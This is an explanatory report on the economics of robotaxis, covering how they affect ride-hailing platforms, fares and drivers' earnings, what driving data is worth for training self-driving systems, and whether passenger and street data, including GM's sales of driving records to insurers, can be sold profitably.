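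Freund and colleagues compare four arrangements: a platform open to both drivers and AV suppliers, a platform that leases AVs, a platform and AV supplier operating as one company, and an AV supplier running a service without drivers. Only the last avoids idle AVs, because it has no drivers to keep happy, but it loses the flexibility that drivers provide.

Without the right contract, there is no limit to how much worse the open platform can be than a single company. A commitment to use the AVs a certain amount solves this and makes the open platform more efficient than leasing AVs or doing without drivers. The platform could then end up paying for an idle robotaxi so that its owner will supply it at all. The commitment also shifts risk from the investors who financed the car to the platform's shareholders.

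Uber's figures don't suggest that idle AVs are a problem yet. The company reported that robotaxis on its platform in Austin and Atlanta made 30% more trips per vehicle per day than those on robotaxi-only platforms, according to Axios' *Uber sees opportunity, not threat, in robotaxis*. But a few hundred robotaxis among thousands of drivers are easy to keep busy. The conflict that Freund and colleagues describe should appear when a city has enough robotaxis for drivers to notice the difference.

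### Whether riders pay less

So far, riders don't seem to have gained much from the wages no longer paid to drivers. In its June 2026 policy paper, *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy*, Uber expects autonomous vehicles to make rides more affordable over time but concedes that this is "not yet true today". The admission is fairly believable because Uber would have every reason to advertise cheaper robotaxi rides if it had them.

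Robotaxi companies have little reason to charge less than ordinary fares. The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Cut Into Rideshare Trips* puts human-driven rides at around $3.25 a mile, using data from Gridwise, whose app helps drivers track their earnings. This is higher than the $2.50 in the earlier example, perhaps because it covers different cities or shorter trips. If a robotaxi costs $2.33 per paid mile, a fare of $3.25 leaves 92 cents for taxes, payment processing, other overheads and profit. The first three came to about 44 cents a mile in the $20 example, so the company could charge the same fare as a human-driven ride and make a profit.

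A company with few cars also has little reason to cut fares. If it can fill its cars at Uber's prices, charging less would mainly mean that more people wait. This should change as fleets grow, because a company with 20,000 cars needs far more passengers to fill them. Today's fares are therefore weak evidence of who will eventually keep the money saved on drivers.

The fares of Waymo, Tesla, Uber and Lyft are hard to compare because they change from minute to minute. A fair comparison needs the same trip at the same time, and it should include waiting time and tips, since robotaxi passengers have no driver to tip. A low fare doesn't prove that the ride cost little to provide, because a company trying to attract its first customers may charge less than its costs and let its investors pay the rest.

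In San Francisco and Los Angeles, Uber has passed on savings from cheaper insurance, so fares there could have fallen even without Waymo. Comparing fares before and after Waymo's arrival would wrongly attribute this effect to robotaxis. But Uber might have kept more of the insurance savings without competition from Waymo.

Riders can also gain time instead of money. Uber reported that waits in Austin and Atlanta were 25% shorter than on robotaxi-only platforms, according to Axios. That figure compares two ways of offering robotaxis, so it doesn't show whether people wait less than they did when every car had a driver.

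### What drivers earn beside robotaxis

Uber's policy paper also contains some of the most direct evidence on how robotaxis affect drivers. In San Francisco and Los Angeles, where Waymo competes with Uber through its own app, drivers' hourly earnings fell in 2025 and they spent less of their time carrying passengers. In Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where robotaxis shared Uber's app with drivers, trips rose and earnings "stayed consistent". Uber concludes that such hybrid networks are better for drivers.

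The decline in California is what we would expect from the models, and Uber had no obvious reason to invent bad news about its own drivers. But Uber does have an interest in the comparison, because the paper argues for hybrid networks, which need Uber, over the robotaxi-only services that threaten it. The paper also gives no figure for the change in earnings in any of the five cities.

Phoenix doesn't fit the argument well, because only about a dozen of the Waymos there were on Uber's app. Drivers in Phoenix so faced much the same competition as drivers in San Francisco, yet Uber says their earnings held up. If anything, Phoenix suggests that a separate robotaxi app doesn't always reduce drivers' pay.

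The number of robotaxis could explain the pattern just as well as the choice of app. Waymo has only a few hundred cars in Austin and Atlanta but provides more than 350,000 rides a week in California. Drivers' earnings also depend on fares, fuel prices and how many other people drive. If more people in Los Angeles started driving for Uber in 2025, hourly earnings would have fallen even without robotaxis. Average earnings can also understate losses, because they leave out drivers who have quit.

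A better test would compare drivers who work mostly inside Waymo's area with those who work mostly outside it in the same city, before and after Waymo arrived. The test would still be imperfect, because drivers can move to avoid the robotaxis, which would increase competition outside the area. Only the platforms have the necessary records. Uber promises to support research on individual markets, but independent researchers would need data on drivers who quit as well as those who stayed.

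The Rideshare Guy, a publication for drivers, also reports that robotaxis are starting to take trips from human drivers. Gridwise's data come from drivers, so they are a useful check on Uber. But people who install an app to track their earnings probably take the work more seriously than the average driver, so their experience may not be typical.

Losing a few passengers matters most to people who drive all week. In the $20 example, a driver with two rides an hour keeps $15.60 an hour. If robotaxis take a tenth of those rides, that falls to about $14. Someone who drives 50 hours a week loses $78 a week, while someone who drives 10 hours loses less than $16 and may not notice.

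### Four drivers for one robotaxi

Uber estimates that in California "one AV does the work of about four drivers", mainly because most drivers work part-time. Worldwide, 61% of Uber's drivers and couriers use the app for less than 20 hours a week, and 85% for less than 40.

The estimate is plausible. At 16 trips a day, a robotaxi makes 112 trips a week, or 28 for each of four drivers. At two trips an hour, each driver would work 14 hours a week, which fits Uber's figures on working time. Together the four would work 56 hours, so one robotaxi does roughly as much as one and a half people working full-time.

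A robotaxi replaces far fewer cars at any one moment than over a whole week, because it keeps working after the drivers have gone home. In the New York simulation, 9,000 AVs replaced 13,000 drivers, or about 1.4 drivers per AV, and provided a worse service.

Waymo's rides in California would take about 3,200 cars, each making 16 trips a day. By Uber's ratio, these cars would do the work of almost 13,000 drivers. The 120,000 robotaxis that Uber hopes to have would do the work of 480,000, or about 5% of its current drivers and couriers. Most Uber drivers are therefore in no immediate danger of losing their work, but the losses will probably be concentrated in a few large cities.

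Robotaxis also create some jobs. The earlier budget includes $16,000 a year per car for cleaning and remote assistance, but even if all of it went to wages, it would pay for less than half a full-time job. Uber itself doubts that most of the affected drivers could move into the new jobs. A night shift at a depot may also not suit someone who drives between university classes.

Some drivers have protested against robotaxis and, judging by the models, they probably have good reason to. Their advocates can either obstruct the technology or campaign for laws that protect drivers, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Uber has become more willing to discuss the issue. In Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push*, Harry Hartfield, Uber's director of policy for autonomous vehicles, says the company won't succeed in places like Chicago, Boston and New York unless it deals with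 the difficult questions.

Protecting drivers' pay can also make replacing them more tempting. If a city's rules raise the cost of a driver by $3 a ride and don't apply to robotaxis, the saving in the example grows from $3.70 to $6.70. Uber warns in its paper that companies may choose cities for this reason rather than because people there need robotaxis most. The arithmetic is sound, though the warning also serves Uber's interests, since the company has often opposed such rules.

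### Whether more cars bring more riders

Khosrowshahi responds to the threat from robotaxis by arguing that demand grows with supply, because more cars mean shorter waits and lower prices, which attract new customers and lead existing ones to ride more often. According to Axios, he told investors that the history of ride-hailing "has always been supply-led" and that early data showed demand for Uber growing in cities with robotaxis, even where the robotaxis weren't on its app.

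Uber enlarged the market for rides when it arrived, because many of its passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home. But taxi drivers still lost business, so a larger market for robotaxi rides doesn't necessarily mean more work for human drivers.

The effect on drivers depends on how many of the robotaxis' passengers are new. If all 112 weekly trips of a robotaxi come from existing ride-hailing customers, it replaces the work of four drivers, and if half of the trips are new, it replaces the work of two. Drivers gain only if robotaxis also lead people to take more human-driven rides, for example because someone who gives up a car needs Uber to get to places robotaxis don't serve.

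Shorter waits for passengers depend on having spare cars nearby, and someone must pay for them. Human drivers earn nothing between trips, so Uber's trips could have grown in San Francisco and Los Angeles while its drivers' hourly earnings fell. A robotaxi's owner bears the cost of that idle time. If nobody can raise fares to cover it, some of the money saved on drivers will go to keeping empty cars on the road.

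## How much is driving data worth to those who train self-driving systems?

A robotaxi records the road even when nobody is on board, so a mile that earns no fare can still help improve the software. But most miles show traffic that the software already handles well, so ordinary driving data is worth little. Recording an hour of it might cost about $50, and a buyer has little reason to pay more. Developers are short of recordings of rare scenes, but these are useful only to companies with a driving system to train.

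### How a recording becomes training data

Waymo's cars combine three kinds of sensor, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights. Lidar measures the shape of the surroundings, and radar measures speeds, even in heavy rain or fog. When a person drives, the car can also store how they steered and braked, so the recording contains both a driving problem and one way to handle it. Near misses are particularly useful because they show what went wrong and how the driver avoided a crash.

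Suppose a mattress falls off a lorry in front of a Waymo. The recording then goes through roughly these steps:

1. Software that Waymo calls the Critic reviews the driving and flags the clip, perhaps because the car braked too late. Feedback from riders and residents can also point engineers to a scene.
2. Automatic labelling software marks the mattress, the lorry and the lanes. People used to do much of this by hand.
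3. Engineers retrain the driving models with the new clip included.
4. The new version drives through the scene in a simulator, along with many others.
5. If it passes Waymo's safety review, Waymo sends it to the cars.

Waymo uses a "closed-loop" simulation, in which other vehicles react to what the software does. If the software brakes hard for the mattress, the simulated car behind has to brake too. A simple replay isn't enough, because the other vehicles would do exactly what they did on the day, whatever the software did.

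Some training, called self-supervision, needs no labels. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained models at Waymo to predict 11 seconds of traffic from the previous five. A computer can check each prediction against the rest of the recording. The researchers got 541 million training examples from 5.6 million miles of driving, because each 30-second clip contains about nine overlapping examples.

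### Waiting for a thousand mattresses

If something happens once in a million miles, a fleet has to drive about a billion miles to record it a thousand times. How long that takes depends on how many cars the fleet has and how far each one drives.

| Fleet | Miles per car per day | Time to record 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 test cars | 150 | 183 years |
| 4,000 robotaxis | 190 | 3.6 years |
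| 1 million customers' cars | 30 | 33 days |

The middle row is close to Waymo's present fleet. Waymo writes that it encounters one-in-a-million events every week. That fits its mileage, since at 6 million miles a week its cars should encounter each such type of event about six times.

The million cars have less of an advantage than the table suggests. They can't upload everything their cameras record, so software in the car has to pick the clips worth keeping, and it is probably worst at recognising the kinds of event it has never been trained on. A fleet's location also limits its data, since even a billion miles of driving in Phoenix would include almost no snow.

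A developer can also make better use of the rare scenes it already has. Baniodeh and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zheng and others, who trained a driving system on 30,000 hours of recordings from 23 kinds of situation. Performance improved with more data, and improved a lot when rare situations made up a larger share of the data. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises the same study as showing that adding rare scenes works better than adding scenes at random. A company that has recorded fewer miles but is good at finding the rare scenes in them could therefore do better than one with more miles.

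### What more data adds

Baniodeh and colleagues give the best public account of how Waymo's models improve with data. They trained 84 models of different sizes and described the prediction error like this:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N the size of the model and D the number of training examples. A, B, α and β are constants. E is the error that would remain even with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, because nobody can be certain whether a pedestrian will turn left or right.

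More data shrinks only the last term, and each extra mile helps less than the one before. The paper doesn't give a value for β, but if it were 0.3, ten times as much data would halve the last term. Going from 10 million to 100 million miles would halve it, and halving it again would take a billion miles in total.

A company with more data also needs more computing to get the full benefit. The researchers estimate that the best amount of data grows in proportion to the amount of computing raised to the power of 0.44, so a developer with ten times the data should use roughly 190 times the computing. A small developer would find that hard even if it got the recordings for free.

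Driving seems to need more data than language. For the same amount of computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed more examples. The researchers suspect this is partly because most driving is uneventful, with cars going straight ahead for long stretches. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025), which used driving data that Waymo has released to researchers, also found that smaller models predicted traffic better with more data, and that larger models did better still when there was enough data.

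In Baniodeh and colleagues' tests, the larger models also drove better in simulation. A simulated drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. This test partly measures how well the software copies people, so it's only indirect evidence about safety.

The improvement also began to flatten. The models may have been nearing the limit of what anyone can predict, or they may have needed more varied data and more detailed inputs. The researchers lean towards the second explanation but leave the question open. If the first is right, Waymo's extra miles would make little difference on this task, and a rival could eventually catch up.

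A car records its own path and the paths of the vehicles around it, and the same paper roughly compares the value of these two kinds of data. The researchers hid the car's own path during training and found that 10 miles of watching other vehicles were worth about 2 to 3 miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. All the data came from Waymo's own sensors, so traffic filmed with a cheap dashcam may be worth less.

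### Five ways to get the miles

| Company | Whose driving it records | What it offers them or its partners | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Its customers' | A car with driver assistance | The price of the car, and the data |
| Waymo | Its own robotaxis' and test drivers' | Rides | Fares, and data for its own system |
| Mobileye | Drivers of other companies' cars | Chips and maps for car makers | Payment for each chip, and road data |
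| Nvidia | Its own and its partners' | A free driving model | Demand for its computers |
| Uber | Hired drivers' and fleet partners' | Data for AV developers | Loyalty, and perhaps fees later |

Tesla has the cheapest way of collecting driving data because its customers pay for the cars, the electricity and the insurance. Lambert (2026) points out in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that these customers also remain legally responsible for the driving. In return, Tesla can use only sensors it can afford to put in every car, and it relies on cameras alone. Waymo pays for every mile itself but also collects lidar and radar data.

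Mobileye, an Israeli company, sells driver-assistance chips and software to many car makers. Some of their cars send back compact descriptions of lanes, signs and road edges, which Mobileye turns into maps. Leaving out most of the video makes the data cheap to send, but also less useful for teaching a car how to respond to unusual obstacles, such as a mattress in the road. Mobileye also plans to put its own robotaxis on American roads in 2027, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*.

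Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, so it benefits if more companies try to build driverless cars. In the summer of 2026 it released Alpamayo, an open-weight model, which developers can download and adapt. A developer that starts from a free model probably needs fewer driving recordings of its own, which helps Nvidia but hurts anyone who hopes to sell them.

### Uber's data cars

Uber launched a team called AV Labs in January 2026 to collect unusual driving scenes (Awan, 2026, *Uber launches AV Labs to collect long-tail autonomous vehicle data*). Praveen Neppalli Naga, Uber's chief technology officer, has called access to good real-world data and models the biggest bottleneck in self-driving. Uber has an obvious interest in that view because it gave up its own driving system but still has a very large number of cars on the road.

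Uber is collecting the data in two ways. The first is a fleet of human-driven Hyundai Ioniq 5s with cameras, lidar and radar, and Nvidia computers to process the recordings. Uber planned to have 500 of them in 2026, for partners including Avride, Waymo and WeRide, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Uber to deploy 500 Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric SUV with sensors*. Bulletin's *Uber expands its autonomous vehicle data collection network* reports that Uber would start with 50 cars and expected the full fleet to record 3.2 million kilometres a month.

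Five hundred cars that together drive about 2 million miles a month would take nearly 42 years to record a thousand examples of an event that happens once every million miles. They are more useful for learning about a new city than for collecting examples of rare hazards, such as mattresses in the road.

The second way could be much bigger. Uber works with 50,000 fleet partners, who own several cars each and find drivers for them. They are due to fit some of these cars with outward-facing sensor kits, according to CBS News' *Uber looks to cash in on self-driving cars*. If they equipped 200,000 cars and each car drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover a billion miles in 50 days. Passengers' fares would already cover the driver and the fuel.

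Zachary Greenberger, who used to work for Lyft and now runs the driving-data company Nexar, doubts that Uber can do this quickly enough. He told CBS News that Uber would need hundreds of thousands of sensors, and that professional drivers get into fewer of the "crazy situations" developers want. Greenberger is a competitor, but the arithmetic supports his first point. His second point is less convincing, because a careful driver can still film someone else's accident.

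Uber advertises more than 100,000 hours of footage from the United States and Europe on its undated page *Driving autonomous forward*, which is short of the 447,000 hours Waymo's researchers used for a single paper.

### Do the most miles win?

Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles without a driver as of a recent safety update covered by CleanTechnica. A million customers' cars together drive that far in nine days. Tesla has far more miles of driving data than Waymo, but Waymo has the larger driverless service. This suggests that the kind of mile matters at least as much as the number, although Tesla's decision to do without lidar complicates the comparison.

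Waymo argues that turning driver assistance into full autonomy is a "false summit". A person ready to take over often brakes before the software's mistake is fully apparent, so the recording never shows what would have happened next. In Waymo's view, billions of simulated or supervised miles can't replace driving with nobody at the wheel.

This claim has some merit, but Waymo has the most to gain from people believing it. Each time a Tesla driver takes over, the car records a moment when a person thought the software was wrong, and these records are also useful. Tesla's approach has already led to a small driverless service, but it is still unclear whether it will lead to a large and safe one.

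In Waymo's own research, Baniodeh and colleagues trained their models only on miles driven by people, leaving out autonomous miles to keep the quality of the data high. Human driving seems useful for teaching software to drive, while driverless miles seem better for finding where it still fails.

Driving many driverless miles doesn't guarantee that a developer can fix the problems it finds. Waymo took its robotaxis off freeways in June 2026 after some entered construction zones, according to Walford. By then the company must have known exactly which scenes it needed. Its fleet kept driving millions of miles a week, but in November California barred Waymo from freeways over the same problem.

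Smaller companies have removed the driver with far fewer cars. Motional has done so in Las Vegas (Broderick, 2026, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*). Nuro began testing without safety drivers around San Francisco in late November and expects to open to the public with Uber and Lucid in early 2027 (Gil, 2026, *Uber’s Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area*). Wayve's London cars still had drivers on board in September (Lewis, 2026, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*). These services show that a developer can start driverless operations with fewer miles than Waymo, but they are too new to show that it can match Waymo.

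### Simulated miles and borrowed knowledge

Simulation makes a large stock of recordings less of an advantage, because engineers can turn one recording of a mattress on the road into thousands of different scenarios. They can move the mattress to another lane, make the road wet or add a cyclist. Waymo drives tens of billions of miles in simulation, and uses them to test its system on some very rare events before its cars meet them on the road. The company doesn't say how many real miles this has saved. Simulators are also limited by how well their designers understand the way people behave.

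General AI models can also replace some recordings. Waymo uses one, trained with Google's Gemini, to interpret scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a crash. A model trained on a huge number of pictures and texts can already recognize a police officer and interpret a raised palm to some extent, so Waymo doesn't need to film thousands of officers first. But these models are too slow to steer a car, and Waymo considers their spatial reasoning too weak to rely on.

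Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate. A chatbot's user can ask again, but a car's mistake on the road can't be undone. That is a good reason to test on real roads for a long time, but a weaker reason to think that a newcomer must repeat all of Waymo's training miles, since testing a system takes different data from building one.

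Waymo's lead in miles may not last long either. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) put the company's total at well over 100 million in December 2025, and it had passed 200 million by August 2026. A rival with a fleet of the same size could record as many in well under a year. But getting permission and money for thousands of driverless cars is difficult, because it requires a system that already works. Waymo's miles have contributed to its lead, but it could only drive so many because its system was already ahead.

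### What a buyer would pay

A developer that wants ordinary driving data can hire people to collect it. At an assumed $50 an hour for a driver and a car, the 447,000 hours in Waymo's study would have cost about $22 million, a small fraction of the $16 billion that Waymo raised in early 2026. Uber's 100,000 hours would cost about $5 million to replace. Sensors and storage would add to both figures, but the totals would probably still be small compared with Waymo's funding.

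The cars in Waymo's study averaged about 12.5 miles an hour, so $50 an hour comes to $4 a mile. If Uber sold all 2 million miles a month from its data cars at that price, it would take in just under $100 million a year, or about 1% of its current adjusted operating profit. Collecting the miles would cost about as much, so Uber would roughly break even.

Rare scenes are worth much more. At $4 a mile, finding an event that happens once in a million miles costs $4 million. The same drive would also capture other rare events, and if there were a thousand kinds, each example would cost $4,000. Uber could undercut that price by using its fleet partners' cars, because passengers already pay for those trips. Selling recordings of rare scenes is the part of Uber's plan most likely to become a real business, if the sensors are good enough and developers can use recordings from a car unlike their own.

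Uber hasn't been consistent about whether it wants to sell its driving data. A spokesperson told CBS News that the company would eventually charge partners a fee, but TechRound quotes Naga as saying, "Our goal is not to make money out of this data." Both statements could be true if the fee only covers costs.

Giving the data away could also make good commercial sense for Uber. It wants several developers of similar ability, and giving them all the same recordings helps the weaker ones most. A developer would pay more for data that its rivals couldn't have, but exclusive deals would make it harder to keep developers evenly matched. Uber instead gets its return through its shares in some of these developers and early access to their cars. Still, helping to train a developer's software doesn't oblige that developer to stay on Uber's app.

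Driving data can have a price, but the price is low for ordinary miles, and most of the value appears only once a company has a car that drives itself. Uber's *Power On* describes how the company's former self-driving unit searched road video for interesting situations, built simulations from them and tested its cars on a closed track. The data didn't give Uber a working robotaxi, and the company got only Aurora shares when it gave the unit up.

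## Can data about passengers and streets be sold?

Some of the data a robotaxi records could interest organizations that don't build driverless cars. An advertiser might want to know that a passenger goes to the gym every Tuesday, and a city might pay for a list of new potholes. However, known prices for car data are very low, and General Motors (GM) got into serious legal trouble for selling it.

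| Data | Possible buyers | What a phone already reveals | What a robotaxi adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip histories | Advertisers, shops, city planners | Where its owner goes all day, if location is on | Exact pickup, route and destination |
| Cabin recordings | Advertisers, AI developers | What its owner reads, watches and buys | Who travels together and what they do on the way |
| Street images | Map makers, cities | Traffic speeds and occasional photos | Frequent, precise views of the same streets |
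| Driving behaviour | Insurers, data brokers | Speed and hard braking | Almost nothing about the passenger, who isn't driving |

Of the data robotaxis collect, trip histories overlap the most with phone location data. A phone can track its owner into a shop, while a robotaxi records only that the passenger got out nearby. An ordinary Uber ride produces much the same record, so removing the driver adds little new data about trips.

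A private car's movements can reveal who owns it, even if the data doesn't include a name, because the car probably spends every night outside its owner's home. A robotaxi carries many strangers a day and returns to a depot, so its route is little use to advertisers unless the company links each trip to a passenger's account.

The best-documented market is for data on driving behaviour. Car insurers want to know how hard their customers brake. Robotaxis remove most of the reason to buy this data, because software does the braking and how it brakes matters only to the fleet's insurer.

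### Terabytes and hundreds of billions

Two forecasts from 2016 drew wide attention to vehicle data. McKinsey estimated that the market for it could be worth $450 billion to $750 billion a year by 2030. *Getting Real about Vehicle Data* (Lanctot, 2019) traces the car industry's serious interest to that report. Also in 2016, Brian Krzanich, then chief executive of the chip maker Intel, predicted that an autonomous car would produce about 4,000 gigabytes of data a day.

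Krzanich added up the output of the sensors, which TelecomTV's *Data is the new oil in the future of automated driving* puts at 20 to 60 megabytes a second for cameras and 10 to 70 for lidar, with very little from radar, sonar and GPS. A "day" here means about an hour and a half of driving, according to Intel's *For Self-Driving Cars, There’s Big Meaning Behind One Big Number*. To produce 4,000 gigabytes in that time, a car needs roughly 11 cameras and a lidar, all at the top of Krzanich's range. At the bottom, the same sensors produce about 1,200 gigabytes.

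The estimate of 4,000 gigabytes a day was technically reasonable. It may even be too low, since Waymo's cars have as many as 29 cameras, according to NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*. But most of that data shows ordinary traffic, which is worth little even for training. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing one day's data costs $80 a month. Intel, which hoped to sell the chips to process the data, conceded that the amount alone wasn't very exciting.

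McKinsey's figure is harder to check because it covers much more than sales of data. The method is clearer in the firm's later, lower forecast of $250 billion to $400 billion a year. *Unlocking the full life-cycle value from connected-car data* (Bertoncello, Martens and colleagues, 2021) bases this forecast on 38 uses of car data that could bring in revenue or reduce costs for anyone in the industry.

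Hammerschmidt's *Study quantifies value of data from the connected car* reports McKinsey's forecast of up to $310 in extra revenue and $180 in savings per vehicle each year. At $490 a car, $400 billion implies about 800 million cars. The revenue includes services such as software updates, which drivers buy for their own sake. The savings needn't involve selling data, since a car maker may save money by using its own data to design a better range of models.

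In 2021 Bertoncello and colleagues at McKinsey also wrote that car makers and data marketplaces typically found few businesses willing to buy their data, and that income had grown more slowly than forecast in the 2016 report. They blamed this partly on poor services and partly on smartphones, which already gave drivers many of the same features. They still expected the market to grow rapidly soon. McKinsey advises companies that want to enter this market, so it has a commercial reason to be optimistic.

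### What buyers paid

The American senators Wyden and Markey (2024) asked car makers about their dealings with Verisk, a data broker that turned records of braking and acceleration into driving reports for insurers. Honda and Hyundai disclosed what Verisk had paid them. GM declined, but California investigators later reported its total income from Verisk and a second broker, LexisNexis.

| Car maker | Cars | Total payment | Per car |
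|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, 2020–2024 | 97,000 | $25,920 | 26 cents |
| Hyundai, 2018–2024 | 1.7 million | $1.04 million | 61 cents |
| GM, 2020–2024 | 8 million, according to press reports | About $20 million | About $2.50 |

GM's price per car is a rough estimate, because the number of cars and the payments may not cover the same period. Even so, $2.50 over several years is far less than the $310 a year in McKinsey's forecast. Hyundai's 61 cents would cover less than six hours of storage for Intel's 4,000 gigabytes.

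The prices may be low partly because an insurer can use a driver's record only when setting that driver's premium. Insurers can also get similar information from a customer's phone, with permission. A car maker could earn more by also selling to other types of buyer than Verisk, but McKinsey's consultants had found few.

Companies that specialised in reselling car data struggled as well. GM invested cash and driver data in Wejo, a British data broker, according to a 2019 Sky News report that Wyden and Markey cite. Wejo shut down in May 2023. Otonomo, an Israeli marketplace for car data, merged later that year with Urgently, an American roadside assistance company.

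These cases are weaker evidence than the prices, since a start-up can also fail because it spends too much or can't raise money. Some demand remained after Wejo closed. GM stopped sending location data to an unnamed partner the month Wejo closed, but a year later it told Wyden's office that it was sharing such data with a different company.

### How GM's driving records reached insurers

GM collected the records through OnStar, a connected-car service that can give directions and call an ambulance after a crash. Drivers could join a feature called Smart Driver, which GM presented as a way to improve their driving. Wyden and Markey found that GM combined the sign-up with consent to receive emails about theft alarms and necessary repairs, so a driver who wanted those emails could easily agree to Smart Driver as well. The long disclosures didn't mention that the records would go to insurers.

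The brokers needed less than 4,000 gigabytes of data a day. One driver's LexisNexis file ran to just over 130 pages and listed the start and end times of 640 trips over six months, according to HotHardware's *Major Car Makers Are Selling Driver Data For Pennies*. The driver's insurance rate reportedly rose by 21%. If the premium had been $2,000 a year, the increase would have cost the driver $420, far more than the roughly $2.50 per car that GM received.

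The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, the American consumer protection agency, brought a complaint in January 2025 over data from millions of vehicles. The FTC finalised its order against GM a year later. For five years, GM can't give location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies, which include brokers that compile files on people for insurers. For 20 years, it also has to do the following, with some exceptions:

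- get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars
- let any American customer ask for a copy of their data and have it deleted
- let drivers turn off precise location tracking if their car has the technology for it
- let drivers opt out of the collection of location and driving data.

In May 2026 GM also agreed to pay a $12.75 million fine in California, subject to court approval, for selling the data of hundreds of thousands of Californians, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026). That is nearly two-thirds of what GM reportedly made from the two brokers nationwide. If the case covered 500,000 people, the fine would be about $25 per person, ten times what GM earned per car.

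GM also has 180 days to delete most of the driving data it still holds, unless drivers agree to let the company keep it. The investigators found that California drivers had avoided the higher premiums because insurers there can't use driving data to set rates.

### Does Alphabet want robotaxis for the advertising?

Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so some people suspect that it wants robotaxis mainly to learn more about their passengers. The suspicion grew in April 2025, when the researcher Jane Manchun Wong found an unreleased privacy page in Waymo's app. According to Engadget's *Waymo has 'no plans' to sell ads to riders*, the page let riders opt out of having their personal information, "including interior camera data associated with your identity", used to train generative AI. It also mentioned sharing data to tailor ads.

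Waymo replied that this was placeholder text that misdescribed an unfinished feature. PYMNTS's *Waymo Denies Plan to Use Robotaxis’ Interior Cameras to Personalize Ads* quotes the company as saying that its machine learning systems aren't designed to identify individuals from the data and that "there are no plans to use this data for targeted ads". Waymo confirmed that it trains models on cabin data, for safety and other purposes. It also uses the cameras to find lost property and check that the car is clean. The denial covers Waymo's plans as of 2025, which could change.

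According to the current policy, which Waymo (2026) last updated in August, the company records video inside the car during trips, but records sound only during calls with support staff or when a passenger turns on the microphones. It uses trip histories to work out where a rider often goes, and may use these inferences to personalise ads.

The policy also allows Waymo to "sell" and "share" identifiers and records of online activity with advertising partners, including social media companies. Under California law, a sale can involve no money, so this could mean, for example, letting a social network recognise Waymo's customers and show them Waymo's own ads. The policy doesn't show that anyone is buying a list of where riders went. However, Waymo's *Do not sell or share my data* refers more loosely to "user personal information", which could cover more.

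Waymo is least clear about cabin video. In the European section, it lists the data it uses for personalised ads, which doesn't include camera footage. The American sections contain no such list and no explicit promise to keep the footage out of advertising.

Under the policy, Waymo won't give Google personal information for Google's own use without the rider's consent, such as when a passenger uses a Google service in the car. But the policy makes an exception for disclosures that Waymo may make to other companies, including some for tailoring ads. Most riders need a Google account to order a Waymo, and Waymo receives their name, email address and profile picture from it.

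So the policy would allow an advertising business, but it is weak evidence that Alphabet built Waymo for one, because many apps that have nothing to do with cars have similar terms. Waymo's finances are better evidence of Alphabet's motive.

### Advertising revenue per ride

Uber's existing advertising business shows roughly how much a ride-hailing company can earn from its data. Uber sells advertisers access to groups of customers selected using its own data, as The Current (2025) describes. An advertiser can pay to reach people who often fly, for instance, without necessarily learning their names. This suits Uber better than selling trip histories, because a buyer could keep using those without paying again, while an advertiser has to pay each time.

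In the second quarter of 2026, Uber's advertising was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year and growing by about 50% a year. Pulse 2.0 reports 3.87 billion trips in that quarter, so advertising brought in about 16 cents per trip, or 1.1% of gross bookings.

Those trips include deliveries, and restaurants and grocery brands have good reason to advertise to someone choosing dinner. A ride may therefore bring in less advertising money than the average trip. Even if rides made up only half of the trips and earned all of the advertising money, each ride would earn just 32 cents.

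Screens inside a robotaxi wouldn't change this much. If advertisers paid $20 per thousand views and each ride had one passenger who saw five ads, the ads would bring in 10 cents per ride.

| Source of money | Amount per ride |
|---|---|
| Five ads on a screen in the car | $0.10 |
| Uber's average advertising revenue per trip | $0.16 |
| Uber's advertising rate applied to a $20 fare | $0.22 |
| Saving from replacing the driver with a busy robotaxi | $3.70 |
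| Driver's wage in the $20 example | $7.80 |

A passenger would have to see 185 of these ads to match the $3.70 saving. If Waymo earned 16 cents per ride from advertising, as Uber does, its half a million rides a week would bring in about $4 million a year. To reach $1 billion a year, it would need about 120 million rides a week, 240 times as many as it provides now.

Sponsored trips could pay much better. A restaurant that expects to make $60 on a table of four might put $10 towards their ride, and Waymo could suggest the restaurant in its app. Under Waymo's privacy policy, when another organisation pays for a ride, including through a coupon or code, the company may already tell that organisation who the passenger was, what the ride cost and where it started and ended. But few rides end at a business that can afford $10 per visit, and Uber could offer the same deal with a human driver.

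Alphabet could also benefit without showing ads in the car. Someone who used to drive to work can spend the journey searching the web or watching YouTube, and Google earns money from both. This applies only to people who give up driving, since Uber passengers can already look at their phones. Alphabet doesn't need to own the robotaxi, because passengers in a Tesla can watch YouTube too.

### Pictures of the street

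Robotaxis probably add the most to what phones can provide by capturing street images. Their cameras and lidar can measure the position of a kerb or a new road sign, and the cars pass the same places repeatedly. Some cities already use sensor data to find potholes, according to Bertoncello and colleagues.

But the data quickly becomes repetitive. If Waymo's service areas contain 20,000 miles of street, the 6 million miles its cars drive each week cover the average street 300 times. A city that repairs potholes once a month needs perhaps one pass a week. Map makers want more frequent updates, for example on road closures, but they can get many of these from phones or car makers' vehicles.

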